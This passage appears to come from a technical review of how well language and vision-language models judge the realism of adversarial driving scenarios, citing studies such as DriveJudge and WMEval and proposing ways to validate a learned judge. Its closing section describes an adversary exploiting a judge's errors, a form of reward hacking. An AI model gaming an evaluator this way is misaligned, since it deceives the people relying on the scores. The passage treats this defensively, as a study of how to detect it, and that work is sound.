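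| Model | Answered "realistic" | Robustness | Random answers at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 12.59 | 13.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 65.7% | 9.48 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0% | 5.60 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3% | 10.74 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 12.37 | 13.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 12.90 | 12.4 |

Four of the six models score lower than random answers would. The ranking mostly reflects how readily each model says "realistic".

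GPT-5 rated the variants realistic less often than the other two newer models did. It may be a worse judge, or it may have detected real oddities. Another testing program had generated the original scenarios, rather than taking them from recorded traffic, under rules such as keeping new vehicles at a safe distance. Some variants also differ from the originals more than a 1% change suggests, because positions are measured from the map's origin. One example vehicle is 273 metres from the origin along one axis, so a 1% change moves it 2.7 metres sideways or along the road, which could put it in another lane. Wu and colleagues replayed all 512 variants in 2024 and found them still realistic, but they don't mention using independent raters.

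The 2025 paper suggests using the robustness score as a target when generating scenarios, which seems premature. An adversary trained this way would be rewarded for scenarios that the language model always accepts, and neither study shows that the model accepts them for good reasons. Adding an equal number of contrived scenarios would be an easy way to improve the test, because a program that always answered "realistic" would then be right only half the time.

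### Judges that watch the driving

Vision-language models take images or video as well as text, so they can watch roughly what a human rater would. The best recent comparison with human judgements of driving is *DriveJudge*, by Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026). They picked clips in which a human driver had scored badly on standard driving rules, then asked people whether the driving was reasonable in context, since a driver may have to cross a lane marking to get round roadworks. People judged the driving reasonable in 76.7% of the 1,083 test clips.

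GPT-5.4 agreed with the human judges on 76.7% of the clips, but a program that called every clip reasonable would do equally well. A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen reasonable clip higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. GPT-5.4 reached 48.6% and Gemini 3.1 reached 56.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

Sun and colleagues' own judge reached 78.9%. It uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to select the rules that matter in a scene, and ordinary code to check whether the car followed them. Among smaller versions, a model fine-tuned to give the score directly reached 68.7%, while one that selected rules reached 78.0%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the models being poor at estimating exact distances. This weakness would matter a great deal when judging adversaries, since cut-ins at 10 and 20 metres can look alike on video.

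But driving can be natural without being reasonable. Every clip in the dataset shows a human driver, including the 15.3% that people labelled as failures. If a developer used this judge to filter adversaries, it would tend to reject those that make the same mistakes as real drivers. Sun and colleagues designed it to evaluate driving software, which should be penalised for such mistakes.

*Robusto-2* (2026) compared answers from people and vision-language models to the same questions about driving clips from Lima and New York. The models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another on ratings and on questions that required reasoning, including how likely a crash was. Their answers were closer to people's on factual questions.

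Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes and other hazards. GPT-5 reported something unusual or dangerous in 97.8% of the clips, but every clip contained such an event, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Asked to explain its answer, GPT-5 identified the right event in only 46.5% of clips, the best result of any model. A model that so often misidentifies the danger is unlikely to judge reliably whether a person would have caused it.

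Vision-language judges may be more useful for ranking than for deciding what passes. *WMEval* (2026) compared one with three human raters on 126 videos of simulated worlds, none of which showed traffic. The judge ranked five video sources in almost the same order as the raters did, but gave higher scores. With a pass mark of 0.7, the judge would have passed all five and the raters only three. The judges in *LangDriveCTRL* also agreed on which system was best, but their estimates of its collision rate ranged from 0.16% to 1.98%. These judges were all language models, so their agreement doesn't show that people would agree with them.

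None of these studies uses a vision-language judge to separate natural conflicts from contrived ones. *WorldLens* (2025) uses a judge to score generated driving videos, and the judge's instructions list unsafe manoeuvres alongside flicker and ghosting as evidence it can cite. These instructions would need rewriting before anyone used the judge to assess an adversary.

### Validating a learned judge

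Developers should first compare the learned judge with human ratings that were not used to train it. The raters, scenes and adversaries should all be new, because the judge can otherwise score well by relying on patterns specific to one simulator. The human-rating protocol in the previous section could supply these ratings. One group's ratings will never perfectly predict another's, so the level of agreement between groups is a realistic target for the judge.

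The test set should also contain real crashes that the judge should accept. Manalu and colleagues drew on a public collection with 9,142 dashcam clips of collisions. Developers would have to reconstruct the vehicles' movements from such footage and draw every clip in the same style, as they would for human raters.

Developers could pair each real crash with a contrived attack that has a similar outcome. A rear-end collision caused by a distracted driver might be paired with one in which three adversaries box in the tested car and the one in front brakes. The judge's score would be the share of pairs in which it rates the real crash as more natural. A judge that only detects crashes would score about 50%, as would one that rates everything as natural. Head-on ramming is too easy to spot, so some attacks should look ordinary until the last second, and others should be strange only because several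 vehicles coordinate.

A judge that passes all of these tests can still fail once an adversary trains against it. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of contrived attacks, an adversary that tries 10,000 of them will find about 100 that the judge accepts, and training will make those more common. Eventually nearly all of the adversary's attacks may be contrived ones that the judge accepts, even though the judge's error rate on the original test set is still 1%.

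Tian and Goel observed something similar in ordinary traffic. They automatically ranked simulated versions of each scene by how closely features such as speed, clearance and collisions matched the recording, then fine-tuned a simulator to prefer the closer matches. With enough rankings, its Sim Agents score rose from 0.721 to 0.739, but the score still eventually dropped if the simulator drifted too far from its original behaviour. With an average of only half a ranking per training scene, the score fell below its starting point as the simulator drifted.

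Developers should save the adversary at several points in training and have people rate new clips from each version. If the judge's score keeps rising while the human ratings fall, the adversary has started to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers can then return to an earlier version, or add the new clips to the judge's training data and repeat the check. Cao and colleagues suggested updating the labels and the reward model this way, but had not tried it because of the labelling involved. Developers should also track how often the tested car fails, because an adversary can score well with both the judge and the human raters by no longer attacking.
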